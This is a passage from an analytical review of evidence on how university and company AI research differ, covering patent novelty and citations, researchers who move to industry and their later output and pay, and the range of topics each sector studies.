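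### Whether Chinese research institutions patent first

If universities supply the new ideas and companies develop them, university patents in a technical area should come before company patents. Zeng and colleagues tested this by counting AI patent applications in each technical class every year and estimating whether more applications from research institutions were followed by more from companies one, two and three years later. Their model controls for permanent differences between classes and for changes that affected all classes in the same year.

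Ten extra patent applications from research institutions were associated with about 0.6 percent more company applications the next year and a similar increase the year after. The average class had 148 company applications a year, so each increase was roughly one application. There was no link after three years.

Zeng and colleagues interpret this as knowledge spreading from research institutions to companies. As a check, they repeated the test with applications from individuals, which did not predict more company applications. They reason that if AI were simply growing in some classes, individuals' applications should have predicted company applications too.

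That check is rather weak, because individuals filed only about 13 applications per class each year and may not respond to the same opportunities as universities. Suppose the government announces a programme on medical imaging. Universities might file within months, while companies wait until they have a product. University applications would then predict company applications even if no company learned anything from a university.

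Zeng and colleagues' main results don't show whether company applications also predict later ones from research institutions, and the model doesn't include companies' own earlier applications. If each sector predicted the other equally well, there would be no reason to think universities lead. For now, the result is consistent with universities in China moving first by a year or two, with a modest effect.

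### University patents outside AI

The best-known evidence that university patents are more basic comes from Trajtenberg, Henderson and Jaffe (1997), in *University Versus Corporate Patents*. They developed several measures from patent citations, including one called generality, which is high when patents from many different fields cite an invention:

generality = 1 − sum of (share of citations from each field)²

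If five patents from image analysis, three from medical devices and two from vehicles cite an invention, its generality is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62. If all ten came from image analysis, its generality would be 0. Trajtenberg and colleagues also measured how much a patent relied on science and what fraction of its citations came from later patents with the same owner. That fraction was much higher for companies than for universities, which suggests that companies kept more of the follow-up work in-house.

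Using these results to show that universities do more basic research is somewhat circular. Kong, Dulleck and colleagues (2023), who adopted the same strategy in *Linguistic metrics for patent disclosure*, explain that researchers start with a difference they expect between university and company patents, and if a new measure shows it, they take this as a sign that the measure is sound. The differences in citations are real, but the link to basic research was partly an assumption.

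Later work found similar differences. Schmid and Fajebe's *Variation in patent impact by organization type* (2019) found that university patents received more citations than company patents. Patents from universities and government agencies were also more general, and more likely to be both highly cited and highly general.

The university advantage disappeared in the mid-1980s, however, according to *Universities as a Source of Commercial Technology* (Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 1995), which covers 1965 to 1988. Citation rates fell for all universities, and a growing share of the patents went to smaller institutions, whose patents had always received fewer citations. The number of university patents rose quickly, but the number of important ones grew much more slowly.

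None of these studies measures novelty directly, since an obvious extension of earlier work can still be useful in many industries. Patent citations are also an unreliable record of influence, because their main purpose is to mark the legal limits of an invention. Arts and Melluso mention a survey of about 380 US inventors in which roughly half of the citations between patents reflected no flow of knowledge.

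### Citations to university patents in AI

Plantec, Sternberger and colleagues (2023), in *Do Universities Lead the Patenting Race for AI-based Inventions Tackling Grand Challenges?*, tested whether the 1997 findings apply to "green AI", inventions that use AI to address some of the century's major challenges. They found the university advantage held overall across 11,502 patent families. But universities contributed much less during the field's first 15 years, and the advantage held only for Chinese universities.

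Both exceptions fit poorly with the view that universities start new technologies and companies take over later. If that view is right, universities should matter most at the beginning, and there is no obvious reason for China to differ. The two exceptions may have one cause. AI patents rose from about 3 percent of all Chinese patents in 2014 to about 20 percent in 2023, according to Fang and colleagues, so Chinese universities probably filed most of their AI patents after the field had matured. The apparent effect of maturity could therefore be an effect of China, or the reverse. Comparing Chinese and other universities within the same years would help to separate the two effects.

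Fang and colleagues also measured which sectors' patents each sector cites. They divided the share of citations that went to a group by that group's share of all patents, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. Equal scores, 0.5 each with two groups or 0.333 each with three, would mean no preference. The table gives their scores for AI patents.

| Citing patents | To research institutions | To private companies | To state-owned companies |
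|---|---|---|---|
| US research institutions | 0.898 | 0.102 | – |
| US companies | 0.475 | 0.525 | – |
| Chinese research institutions | 0.596 | 0.171 | 0.233 |
| Chinese private companies | 0.212 | 0.467 | 0.321 |

(In the US rows, the second column covers all companies, almost all of which are private.)

In Fang and colleagues' data, US companies cited the average patent from a research institution about 90 percent as often as the average company patent (0.475 / 0.525 = 0.90). This doesn't support their introduction's description of US universities as an "ivory tower" whose patents private firms seldom use. The gap was much wider among US research institutions, which cited company patents only about a ninth as often as each other's.

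They also conclude that Chinese private companies build more on the state sector (research institutions and state-owned companies) than on other private companies, but this compares two groups combined with one. The figures for research institutions and state-owned companies, 0.212 and 0.321, add up to 0.533, which is more than the 0.467 for private companies. If private companies had no preference, any two of the three groups would add up to 0.667, so 0.533 is below the neutral level. Chinese private companies cited the average research institution patent only 45 percent as often as the average private one.

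On these figures, US companies use university AI patents more readily than Chinese private companies do. The US figure could be too low, because companies often cite their own earlier patents. If the data include those citations, US companies may prefer university patents to other companies' patents.

Chinese research institutions cited one another's patents about three and a half times as often as private companies' patents. This could partly explain why Plantec and colleagues found an advantage only in China. A preference for other universities' patents adds few citations where universities own 2 percent of the patents, but many more where they own a fifth. It would be worth counting only the citations that Chinese university patents receive from companies.

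### Universities patent only some of their inventions

A professor can get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and patents are expensive, so a university has most reason to apply for one when it expects a company to pay for a licence. A company that makes products has other reasons, such as stopping rivals from copying a feature or having something to bargain with in a dispute, so it may patent many routine improvements.

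This could make universities look more novel than they are. Suppose each sector makes 1,000 inventions, 100 of them highly novel. Universities patent 100 of their inventions, including 19 of the highly novel ones, and companies patent 800, including 80 of the highly novel ones. Then 19 percent of university patents and 10 percent of company patents are highly novel, even though the sectors are equally inventive. That gap is about the same as the one in the language-processing patents before controls. The university advantage disappeared in the 1980s, when universities were patenting more of what they invented, which fits this explanation.

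In AI, patent data could also be biased the other way, understating the novelty of university research. Many of the field's most original ideas are mathematical methods, which are hard to patent in the United States unless the application ties them to a practical use. University researchers often release such methods as papers and free software, so their most novel work may never appear in patent records. Arts and Melluso list "generative adversarial network" among the scientific phrases that recent patents reuse most. The idea came from a university paper, but in a count of patents by owner, the credit goes to whoever patented the later uses.

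It is hard to tell which of these biases is larger. One way to find out would be to compare how often university and company papers with equal novelty scores led to patents. If universities patented mainly their most novel work while companies patented nearly everything, the academic lead in patent novelty would mostly result from selection.

### Inventions by professors that companies own

Most of these studies sort patents by owner, so they count a professor's invention as industry work if a company holds the patent. This can happen when a company funds the project under a contract that gives it the patent, or when a professor founds a company that files for the patent in its own name.

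Fraunhofer ISI's *Academic patents as a new indicator of technology transfer from universities* reports, using European data, that public research organisations, such as national laboratories, filed a little over 80 percent of the patent applications that involved them. A study that counted only these organisations' own filings would miss the rest, and the same method would miss a larger share of the applications involving universities.

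The European Patent Office's *The role of European universities in patenting and innovation* counts inventions that come from universities, regardless of who applies for the patent. By this measure, more than 10 percent of the patents that European applicants filed at the office in 2019 came from universities. The figure covers all technologies, so the share in AI could be quite different.

Universities own so few patents that even a small share of professors' inventions being owned by companies could distort the comparison. Companies alone applied for 21,669 of the language-processing patents. If 2 percent of those had a professor among the inventors, that would be about 430 patents, nearly as many as the 470 that academia owned. Counting them as academic would hardly change the company average, but it could change the academic average a great deal. The academic lead would shrink if these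 patents resembled other company patents, but not if they resembled university ones.

Inventors' names can help identify people who both patent and publish, but they don't settle which sector deserves the credit. The economist Kazuyuki Motohashi found that 27 percent of AI patents had an inventor who had also published an academic AI paper. Some of these inventors are probably professors whose patents belong to companies. Others are probably company scientists who publish at conferences, or former academics, who tend to patent more after they move to a company. Because many of the same people produce both papers and patents, a difference between the two doesn't necessarily mean that different people had the ideas.

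Patents complicate the idea that universities make discoveries and companies develop them. A company researcher may publish a new method and patent a product that uses it, in which case both steps took place in the same company. If a professor does the same and assigns the patent to a corporate sponsor, the records show an academic discovery and a company invention, although one person was responsible for both.

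### Differences in how the two sectors write patents

University and company patents also differ in how clearly they describe an invention. Kong and colleagues applied 64 measures of vocabulary, grammar and structure to 40,949 US applications from 2000 to 2019. Company applications were 0.4 standard deviations harder to read than university applications and required 1.1 to 1.6 more years of education to understand.

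Kong and colleagues checked whether university and company patents differ in readability only because the two sectors invent different things. They compared applications in the same narrow technical class, applications drafted by the same attorney, and applications that cited the same earlier patents. They think some companies are unclear on purpose, because a clear description helps competitors. Companies known for licensing their patents, such as IBM and Qualcomm, wrote more readable ones, which fits this explanation. Some companies may also list many examples to hide the version that works best.

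The applications covered nanotechnology, batteries and electricity, so the gap in AI could be larger or smaller. But the same incentives exist in AI, and they could affect any novelty score that depends on a patent's wording. Suppose a university and a company each invent a way to predict crop disease by applying a graph neural network to satellite images. The university's patent names the network and the images, while the company's describes "a trained model" that receives "sensor data". A score based on the distance between technical terms may be higher for the university's patent because it contains an unusual pair of terms, even though the inventions are the same.

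A long list of examples could have the opposite effect, because uses in banking, medicine and traffic control would add distant pairs of terms, as standard legal wording can. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the companies in the sample write their patents and which parts the researchers analyse.

The text of university patents also often comes partly from academic papers. Kong and colleagues note that inventors often paste large blocks of a related article into the description they give the university's attorney. This could raise a patent's score on a measure that counts phrases no earlier patent has used, because a phrase can be new to patents but already familiar to scientists.

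Studies that look only at patents often seem to treat a phrase as new even though a paper used it earlier. Of the phrases that Arts and Melluso found in both papers and patents, 57 percent appeared first in a paper. Their method slightly favours patents, because it compares a patent's filing date with a paper's publication date, and a paper may take months to come out. University patents reuse more scientific phrases, so a patent-only study probably overstates their novelty more than that of company patents.

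Checking each new phrase against earlier papers as well as patents would remove much of this error. To account for differences in clarity, researchers could compare applications by the same attorney, as Kong and colleagues did. If university AI patents still scored higher than company patents from the same attorney, drafting style would be less likely to explain the gap.

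## Researchers who move from universities to companies

University and company research could differ because the two sectors hire different people or because those people work in different conditions. If companies preferred to hire people who write conventional papers, company papers would score lower on novelty even if working at a company didn't change how anyone worked. Comparisons of teams can't rule this out, so several studies have followed the same researchers as they moved. They show fairly convincingly that researchers publish much less after they join a company. There is also some evidence that their papers become less novel, but it is harder to be sure that the company is the cause.

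### Separating the workplace from the people it hires

Following one person keeps her training and most of her ability constant. Her work may still change for reasons unrelated to her employer, because she gets older and the field moves on. Difference-in-differences is a method that allows for this by subtracting the change in a comparison group over the same years. Here is an example with invented novelty scores:

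| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who moved to a company | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Similar researchers who stayed at a university | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.01 |

effect of moving = −0.03 − (−0.01) = −0.02

The two groups have the same score afterwards, so a comparison of company and university researchers in that year would show no gap. Comparing the movers only with their earlier selves would mean attributing the whole fall of 0.03 to the company, although the score of the researchers who stayed also fell by 0.01.

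The calculation assumes that the movers would also have fallen by 0.01 if they had stayed. Nobody can observe this, so researchers usually check whether the two groups were following similar paths before the move. Similar paths make the assumption more plausible, but something other than the move could still have caused a change at the same time.

Researchers who change jobs have to leave old projects and start new ones, even if they move to another university. Comparing those who move to companies with those who stay put could therefore make the disruption of changing jobs look like an effect of working at a company.

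### How many researchers move, and for how much money

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on AI researchers' jobs. It links publication records in Microsoft Academic Graph to US employment records and tracks 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

The definitions behind the 68 percent figure are broad. Industry means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals. A researcher is anyone who has written a paper and published mostly in AI or a closely related field. Someone who wrote two AI papers as a student and now maintains a shopping website would still count. The figure therefore describes where people with research experience work, not where the research happens.

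Industry's share of AI papers rose much less than its share of AI researchers over roughly the same period, from 27 to 32 percent. These shares imply that the average academic researcher wrote about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher at the start of the period and about 4.5 times as many at the end.

Other counts show the same trend but give different percentages. An article from MIT's Sloan business school reports that about 70 percent of people with a PhD in AI take jobs in private industry, up from 20 percent two decades earlier. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, matched about 150,000 people who had published computer science papers to their online professional profiles. Among those with PhDs, 39 percent of 2005 graduates were working in industry three years later, compared with 53 percent of 2020 graduates.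 This group covers all of computer science, which may be why the increase is smaller.

Pay probably explains a lot of this. Akcigit and colleagues report these yearly earnings for the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers, in 2015 dollars:

| Sector | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | about $1,550,000 |

Men in industry earned about $158,000 on average between 2011 and 2021, compared with $93,000 for men in academia. The industry figures are probably too low because they leave out unexercised share options, and the academic average includes some doctoral students and part-time teachers. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) mentions that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, but most researchers face a smaller difference in pay between industry and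 academia.

Schneier and Sanders also cite evidence that people accept about 20 percent less pay for industry research jobs that let them publish than for similar jobs that don't. This gives companies another commercial reason for openness, because they can pay less if they let staff publish. It also means that the people who take the most secretive jobs may be those who already cared least about publishing.

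Professors such as Geoffrey Hinton, who joined Google in 2013, make the best-known moves but only a small share of the total. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 221 professors at North American universities who accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, about 15 a year, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a summary of workshop presentations. Most movers are younger. Akcigit and colleagues found that 6.6 percent of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry in 2021, compared with 1.1 percent of those 40 or over.

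### Companies hire people after a success

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAlex to study who moves from universities to companies, and found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to go. Schneier and Sanders report that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. They say the estimate comes from a model based on nearly seven million papers.

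A ratio of 100 is less extraordinary than it sounds because it compares two extreme groups. It would result if 5 percent of the young stars and 1 in 2,000 of the veterans moved each year. Age alone made a sixfold difference in the US data.

Highly cited researchers could be more likely to move to companies because companies want them or because they want to work there. Miserocchi and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes reviews and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They followed about 18,000 authors who first submitted to it between 2017 and 2020.

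Luck plays a considerable part in these decisions. In a 2014 experiment, NeurIPS, another leading conference, had some papers reviewed twice. Miserocchi and colleagues report that the second review rejected 60 percent of the papers accepted in the first. Two authors with equally good papers can therefore get different results.

Accepted authors still differ from rejected ones on average, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in age, education, earlier papers, previous jobs and reviewers' scores. They left out anyone who already worked for one of six "top firms" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft).

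Acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. Without the weights, the increase was only about 2 points. Students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a PhD) gained the most, about 9 points after three years, but this effect applied mainly to men. For women at the same career stage, acceptance had no lasting effect on moves to top firms, but it raised the chance of a tenure-track job (the route to a permanent university post) by about 7 points in the first two years.

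Weighting reduced the accepted papers' lead in average review score from more than 2 points to 0.38 on a ten-point scale. They may still have been slightly better, but a gap this small seems unlikely to account for the whole effect. The result is good evidence that the largest companies respond to a recent success and don't just attract people who would have applied anyway.

This makes it harder to study what happens after a move. If companies hire people just after their best work, those people are likely to do less well in the following years wherever they go.

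### Fewer papers and more patents

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia for industry with researchers of the same age, in the same field and year, who moved from one academic job to another. They ignored the year just before the move, when people may be distracted by looking for a job. In earlier years, papers and patents had followed similar trends in both groups.

Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry published 65 percent fewer papers a year and had 530 percent more patents, relative to the other movers. The second figure looks more dramatic than it is, because few academics have any patents. The table applies the estimated changes to the movers' averages before the move:

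| Yearly output per mover | Before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.09 | 0.74 |
| Patents | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Chance of at least one paper | 65% | 35% |
| Chance of at least one patent | 4% | 10% |

The average mover produced about one more patent every three years and about four fewer papers over the same period. The chance of having any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, and about nine in ten movers still had none that year. The large percentage increase in patents must therefore come partly from a small group with several patents each. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 18 times as many patents.

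The fall in papers is much more certain, with a plausible range of 57 to 71 percent. Akcigit and colleagues describe the lower chance of publishing as a one-third reduction, but a drop of 30 percentage points from 65 percent is nearly a half. The fall in the number of papers was gradual, reaching about 25 percent in the year of the move, 49 percent a year later and 59 percent the year after that. One likely reason is that people were still publishing work they had done at their universities. If so, a study of only the first year or two after a move would partly measure academic research.

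Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall with different data. They compared people who joined the six top firms with people who started tenure-track jobs. After five years, the yearly output of those at the firms had dropped by about 57 percent relative to the tenure-track group. The relative drop was 46 percent for AI papers and 65 percent for papers in other areas of computer science. The tenure-track group also published a little less at first but recovered, while those at the firms did not.

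The two studies differ on how productive the movers were before they moved. Akcigit and colleagues found that people who left for industry had published 2.09 papers a year, compared with 3.39 for people who moved within academia. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the top firms had published more than those who started tenure-track jobs, especially in AI. Both findings can be right, because Google and Meta can be more selective than the average employer outside academia, and people who move between universities include established professors with large research groups.

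Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year, and about 1,980 in other areas of computer science, are missing from the public record because researchers chose top firms over academic jobs. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation that could be wrong in either direction, because researchers' output rose steeply before they joined the firms. If they were working unusually hard to get hired, the estimate is too high, and if they would have kept improving at a university, it is too low.

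The estimated loss to the public record may be too high for another reason. Universities have a limited number of tenure-track jobs, so when one researcher turns a job down to join Google, somebody else usually gets it and publishes too, though perhaps a little less. The loss would then be the difference between the two people's output, rather than everything the first would have written.

### Novelty and citations after a move

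*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, the most direct evidence on how moving affects novelty, reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact after they move to industry. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* summarizes the study as also finding that the work becomes less disruptive. Liang and colleagues found that company teams' work was less novel than academic teams' work. Since novelty also tends to fall when researchers move, that gap may not come only from the people companies hire.

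The result on impact is more surprising, because company papers attract more citations than academic ones. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, covered 60,701 researchers and matched the 4,751 who moved from academia to industry with similar researchers. A mover's citation rank first rose by 5 to 8 points, but then fell by about 0.7 points for each year in industry. At that rate, the gain would disappear after 7 to 11 years.

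The initial rise suggests that hiring people who were already highly cited doesn't fully explain companies' citation advantage, since the same people's standing improved when they arrived. The later decline is harder to interpret. Someone who has spent eight years at a company may have become a manager, and people who joined that early belong to a different generation from those who joined during the deep learning boom.

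Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the top firms became more likely, relative to people who started tenure-track jobs, to write an AI paper that reached the most cited tenth within three years. This increase lasted, but the people who joined firms also became less likely to write such a paper in other areas of computer science, and about 10 percentage points less likely to write anything that anyone cited.

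These results can both be true, because average impact and the number of highly cited papers measure different things. A researcher might publish ten papers in five years at a university, one of them highly cited, and then four in five years at a company, two of them highly cited and two never cited. She would have more highly cited papers but fewer papers with any citations. Whether her average impact rose or fell would depend on how the study treats the two uncited papers and the years in which she published nothing.

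The samples differ as well. The six top firms can offer computing power and an audience that smaller companies can't, so findings about people who join them may not apply to everyone who moves to industry. It would help to know whether the falls in novelty and impact reported in the 2025 article also appear among people who joined those six firms.

### Does the company make people less novel?

The simplest explanation for the fall in novelty in the 2025 result is that companies push researchers towards safer or more commercial work, but several other explanations are also possible.

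Researchers who move to companies may be doing equally unusual work that the companies don't disclose. Papers and patents can't show whether they are, because they publish only about a third as many papers as before and most have no patents in a given year. Nobody can calculate a novelty score for someone who has stopped publishing, so the result applies only to people whose employers still let them publish and who still want to.

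People may also have different tasks in their new jobs. A researcher who used to choose her own problems might now be responsible for making a speech recogniser more accurate. Some of them probably stop doing research, although Miserocchi and colleagues found that graduates with more AI papers were more likely to start as research scientists and less likely to start as engineers. A change of task counts as an effect of industry if we want to know whether the same person produces less novel work at a company, but not if we want to know whether company researchers are less original when they are free to explore.

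Career stage is a more serious problem, because so many movers are young. A doctoral student's papers partly reflect the ideas of a supervisor, who may have suggested the topic and the literature to cite. That influence ends when the student graduates, whether the next job is at Microsoft or at another university. The student might also work on a wide range of projects before settling on a speciality. A fair comparison would match movers with people who left the same kind of position in the same year but stayed in academia. Comparing movers with established professors would confuse the effect of joining a company with the effect of leaving a supervisor.

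Researchers may also move just after an unusually good year. For example, a researcher whose papers usually rank around the 60th percentile for citations might have a year at the 85th, get an offer from a company, and then return to the 60th. A before-and-after comparison could show a fall of up to 25 points even though her new employer had no effect. This is plausible because the ICLR results show that success itself leads to job offers, and because researchers publish a surge of papers before they join top firms.

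But this explains a fall in impact better than a fall in novelty. Companies seem to hire people for their publications and citations, and there is no evidence that they hire for unusual combinations of ideas. In Zhao and colleagues' language-processing data, highly novel papers were cited less. If that holds for researchers who move, the work that gets them hired may be less novel than their usual work, and the novelty of their work should rise after they move. The idea that researchers move at a peak also fits poorly with the 2021 study, in which citation rank rose at first.

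Moving to a company seems more likely than not to lower the novelty of what a researcher publishes. It's much less clear that it lowers the novelty of what she thinks of or works on. The fall in the number of papers is better established, because separate studies by Akcigit and colleagues and by Miserocchi and colleagues both found it, and both used people who changed jobs as the comparison group.

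Comparing the later novelty of accepted and rejected ICLR authors would not reliably show how moving to a company affects novelty, even though the decisions are partly a matter of luck. Acceptance led only about 3 to 7 in 100 authors to join a top firm when they otherwise would not have. It could also have changed the careers of the others, by helping them win grants or encouraging them to continue with the same topic, and any difference in novelty could come from those changes.

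People who go back to universities would provide a more useful test. About 30 percent of the US researchers who left academia were no longer in industry five years later. If those who returned wrote more novel papers again, career stage and an early peak would be poor explanations for the earlier drop, because neither reverses when someone changes employer. Secrecy and different tasks could still explain it. To separate those two, a study could compare the same researchers before and after their company changed its publication rules.

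### What movers, companies and universities gain or lose

AI researchers who left for industry earned 63 percent more after three years than those who moved within academia. Among scientists in all fields, the difference was 23 percent.

Some researchers get part of the benefit of moving to a company without leaving their university. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021. The true figures are probably higher, because the employment records miss most consulting work.

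Companies value recruits enough to pay to meet them. Sponsors of ICLR pay between $5,000 and $100,000 for a booth and other publicity, and several of the top firms do so every year. Students and postdocs whose papers the conference accepted were about 10 percentage points more likely to work for a sponsor within three years. MIT Sloan's article treats researchers, data and computing power as the three inputs to AI research. Companies have more data and computing power than universities, so a talented researcher may be able to do more at a company.

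When AI professors move to companies, universities lose teachers as well as researchers. In a study summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy*, Gofman and Jin found that after these departures, graduates of the affected universities founded fewer and less successful AI start-ups, and those start-ups found it harder to raise early funding. The sample included 363 entrepreneurs and 177 start-ups. Counts of papers and patents would miss this loss because they don't record what students might have done with techniques they never learned. Gofman and Jin suggested studying how much the professors' new employers gained, which would show whether those gains made up for the loss.

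## The range of topics each sector studies

Novelty scores apply to one paper or patent at a time, so a sector's average doesn't show how much its papers differ from one another. A sector could publish only unusual papers and still cover few topics. The best evidence suggests that company AI research covers a narrower range of topics than other AI research, and that the variety of the whole field stopped growing in about 2017. It's much less clear that companies caused the field's variety to stop growing.

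### Unusual papers in a narrow sector

Suppose companies publish 100 papers in a year, all using neural networks to interpret whale song. This combination is rare in the field as a whole, so every paper is highly novel. Universities publish 100 ordinary papers, ten on each of ten familiar topics. The sum of the squares of the topics' shares, which is also used in the generality measure for patents, shows how concentrated each sector's papers are by topic.

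The companies score 1² = 1, the highest possible, and the universities score 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The companies' average paper is more novel, but the universities' papers are far more varied.

The variety of topics a sector studies also depends on how much its members overlap. Ten universities that each specialise in a different topic cover ten topics between them, while ten companies that all work on the same five topics cover only five, even though each company is broader than any of the universities.

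Variety matters because new ideas often draw on older ones that few people were working on. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) give the example of AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016 by combining deep learning with traditional search methods. They concede that some variety is useless, such as when researchers stick to an old method because they lack the skills or equipment for a better one.

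### Companies and universities compared

Klinger and colleagues ran the first large test of whether companies study a narrower range of AI topics. They downloaded 1.84 million papers, posted up to August 2020, from arXiv, an online archive where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. They picked out the AI papers by subject category and vocabulary. They then used software to group words that tend to occur in the same papers into 750 topics, and removed the uninformative ones, which left about 560.

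They used three measures of diversity:

| Measure | Rises when | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Papers are spread evenly over topics | How different the topics are |
| Weitzman | Topics are far apart | How many papers each topic has |
| Rao-Stirling | Papers are spread evenly over topics that are far apart | Neither |

The third measure multiplies the shares of two topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results for all pairs. Topics that rarely appear in the same paper count as distant. If half of a sector's papers are about face recognition and half about video tracking, and the distance is 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the other half were about medical law, at a distance of 0.9, the score would be 0.225.

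Klinger and colleagues calculated three measures of diversity, each in three ways. A larger collection usually contains more topics, so they compared random samples of equal size, 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. They repeated this 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on all nine versions of the measures.

This is good evidence about papers with a company author as a whole, but about 60 percent of them also had an author from a university or similar institution, so the test doesn't isolate research done only by companies. A few large employers also account for much of the company research. In early 2020, 15 companies took part in almost a fifth of all the AI papers. A thousand papers from a few employers would probably overlap more in topic than a thousand from hundreds of universities, even if companies had no preference for narrow research.

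The evidence that individual companies study a narrower range of topics is weaker. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, using data for 2018 to 2020 and adjusting for how much each one published. Companies were less diverse on eight of the nine versions of the diversity measure, but judging by the t-statistics, only two of the differences were significant at the 5 percent level. The results table marks every estimate with significance stars, even those with t-statistics close to zero, so many of the stars must be wrong.

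Klinger and colleagues also report a stronger effect after adding a separate adjustment for every organisation. But no organisation changed sector, so that model can't separate the effect of being a company from the effect of being a particular company, such as Google. The company sector may be narrow more because companies choose the same topics than because each company chooses few.

The same analysis put MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. Smaller universities in other countries tended to be broader for their size. Klinger and colleagues warn that these estimates are very imprecise. The estimates may also make the biggest publishers look too narrow, because the model assumes that every doubling of an organisation's papers adds the same amount of diversity. In practice the gains probably shrink once an organisation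 covers most topics. Comparing equal-sized samples from each university, as the researchers did for the sectors, would avoid this problem.

The two sectors also chose different topics. Companies were more likely to study recommendation systems, advertising, language and the hardware that runs neural networks. Academics did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics, and on methods outside deep learning, such as algorithms that imitate swarms. They also did relatively more on self-driving vehicles, a topic often associated with companies.

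Companies' choice of topics explains only a little of their citation advantage. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received about 2.5 times as many citations as others after adjusting for year and team size, and about 2.1 times as many after also adjusting for detailed topic. This gap is much larger than the 20 percent that Liang and colleagues found for purely company papers, partly because Klinger and colleagues included mixed teams and didn't adjust for the authors' earlier reputations. Klinger's method also gives more weight to a few very highly cited papers.

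### Concentration in computer science since 2017

Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of AI research as a whole rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017, then fell slightly in some versions of the analysis. The pattern was broadly the same when they used a wider definition of AI, a different topic model, or an equal number of papers from each year, although the Weitzman measure gave less consistent results.

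Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, extend the data to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million computer science abstracts and measured how unevenly the keywords were distributed, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient was flat from 1990 until the Transformer appeared in 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years.

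Lu and colleagues study computer science as a whole and don't separate industry from academia, so their results can't show which sector narrowed, or even that AI research did. AI grew from 40 percent of computer science papers to over 55 percent in the same period, which could make AI's keywords more dominant even if AI researchers didn't change what they study.

They also traced 918,862 occasions when a researcher switched between AI, computer systems and theory. About 54 percent of the switches were into AI. The other 46 percent could all have been out of AI, so its net gain may have been as small as about 70,000 switches over 36 years.

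Lu and colleagues present falling confidence among peer reviewers as a further sign of strain. In the 73,089 reviews they studied, reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. These scores don't measure the range of topics, though reviewers may well feel less confident if researchers are moving into unfamiliar subjects. The reviews from before 2021 also come almost entirely from one conference, ICLR, while most of the other venues appear only from 2023. Lu and colleagues rescaled the scores for each venue, but this may not fully remove the effect of the change in venues.

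### Whether the two sectors are converging

A field's range of topics can narrow because each sector studies fewer topics or because both sectors increasingly study the same ones. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, tested the second possibility with the same 17,783 language-processing papers they used to compare novelty. For each year, they counted how often academic and company papers mentioned each method, tool, dataset and metric, then measured the cosine similarity between the two lists of counts.

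The similarity rose gradually from 2000 and much faster after 2018, when both sectors took up the Transformer and language models such as BERT. A second measure, based on the meaning of titles and abstracts, showed a similar trend. Ideas also went out of date faster. After 2018, papers published only three years apart had noticeably less in common than before.

Some of the increase could come from the growing number of papers. Suppose both sectors choose from the same 1,000 methods with the same preferences. If companies publish 20 papers in a year, the list of methods they use will miss most of the 1,000 and look different from the academic list. With 200 papers, the two lists will look more alike even though preferences haven't changed. Zhao and colleagues checked how much their measure varied between random samples. That check doesn't remove the bias, but comparing the same number of papers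 from each sector every year would.

Comparing academics with other academics would also help. If two random halves of academia became more alike at the same rate as academia and industry did, the whole field would be moving towards a few popular methods, and the boundary between the sectors would explain little of the convergence.

The convergence is probably real, since the Transformer's rise in both sectors is hard to dispute. But Zhao and colleagues say they can't tell which sector leads, and citations don't settle the question. Company papers have received a growing share of citations since 2013, yet academic papers still receive more than half of citations from both sectors. Since 2016, academics have also shown a slightly stronger preference for citing one another.

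### How companies could shape academic topics

Jee and Sohn used citation distance to measure how much papers shaped later research, and found that company papers shaped it more. They divided the citation network of 56,981 AI papers from 2006 to 2016 into 22 communities, such as robotics and computer vision. In each community, they found the main path, a chain of papers through which much of the community's knowledge passed. They then counted the citation steps from every paper to the nearest main path. A paper is one step away if a paper on the path cites it, and two steps if there is another paper in between.

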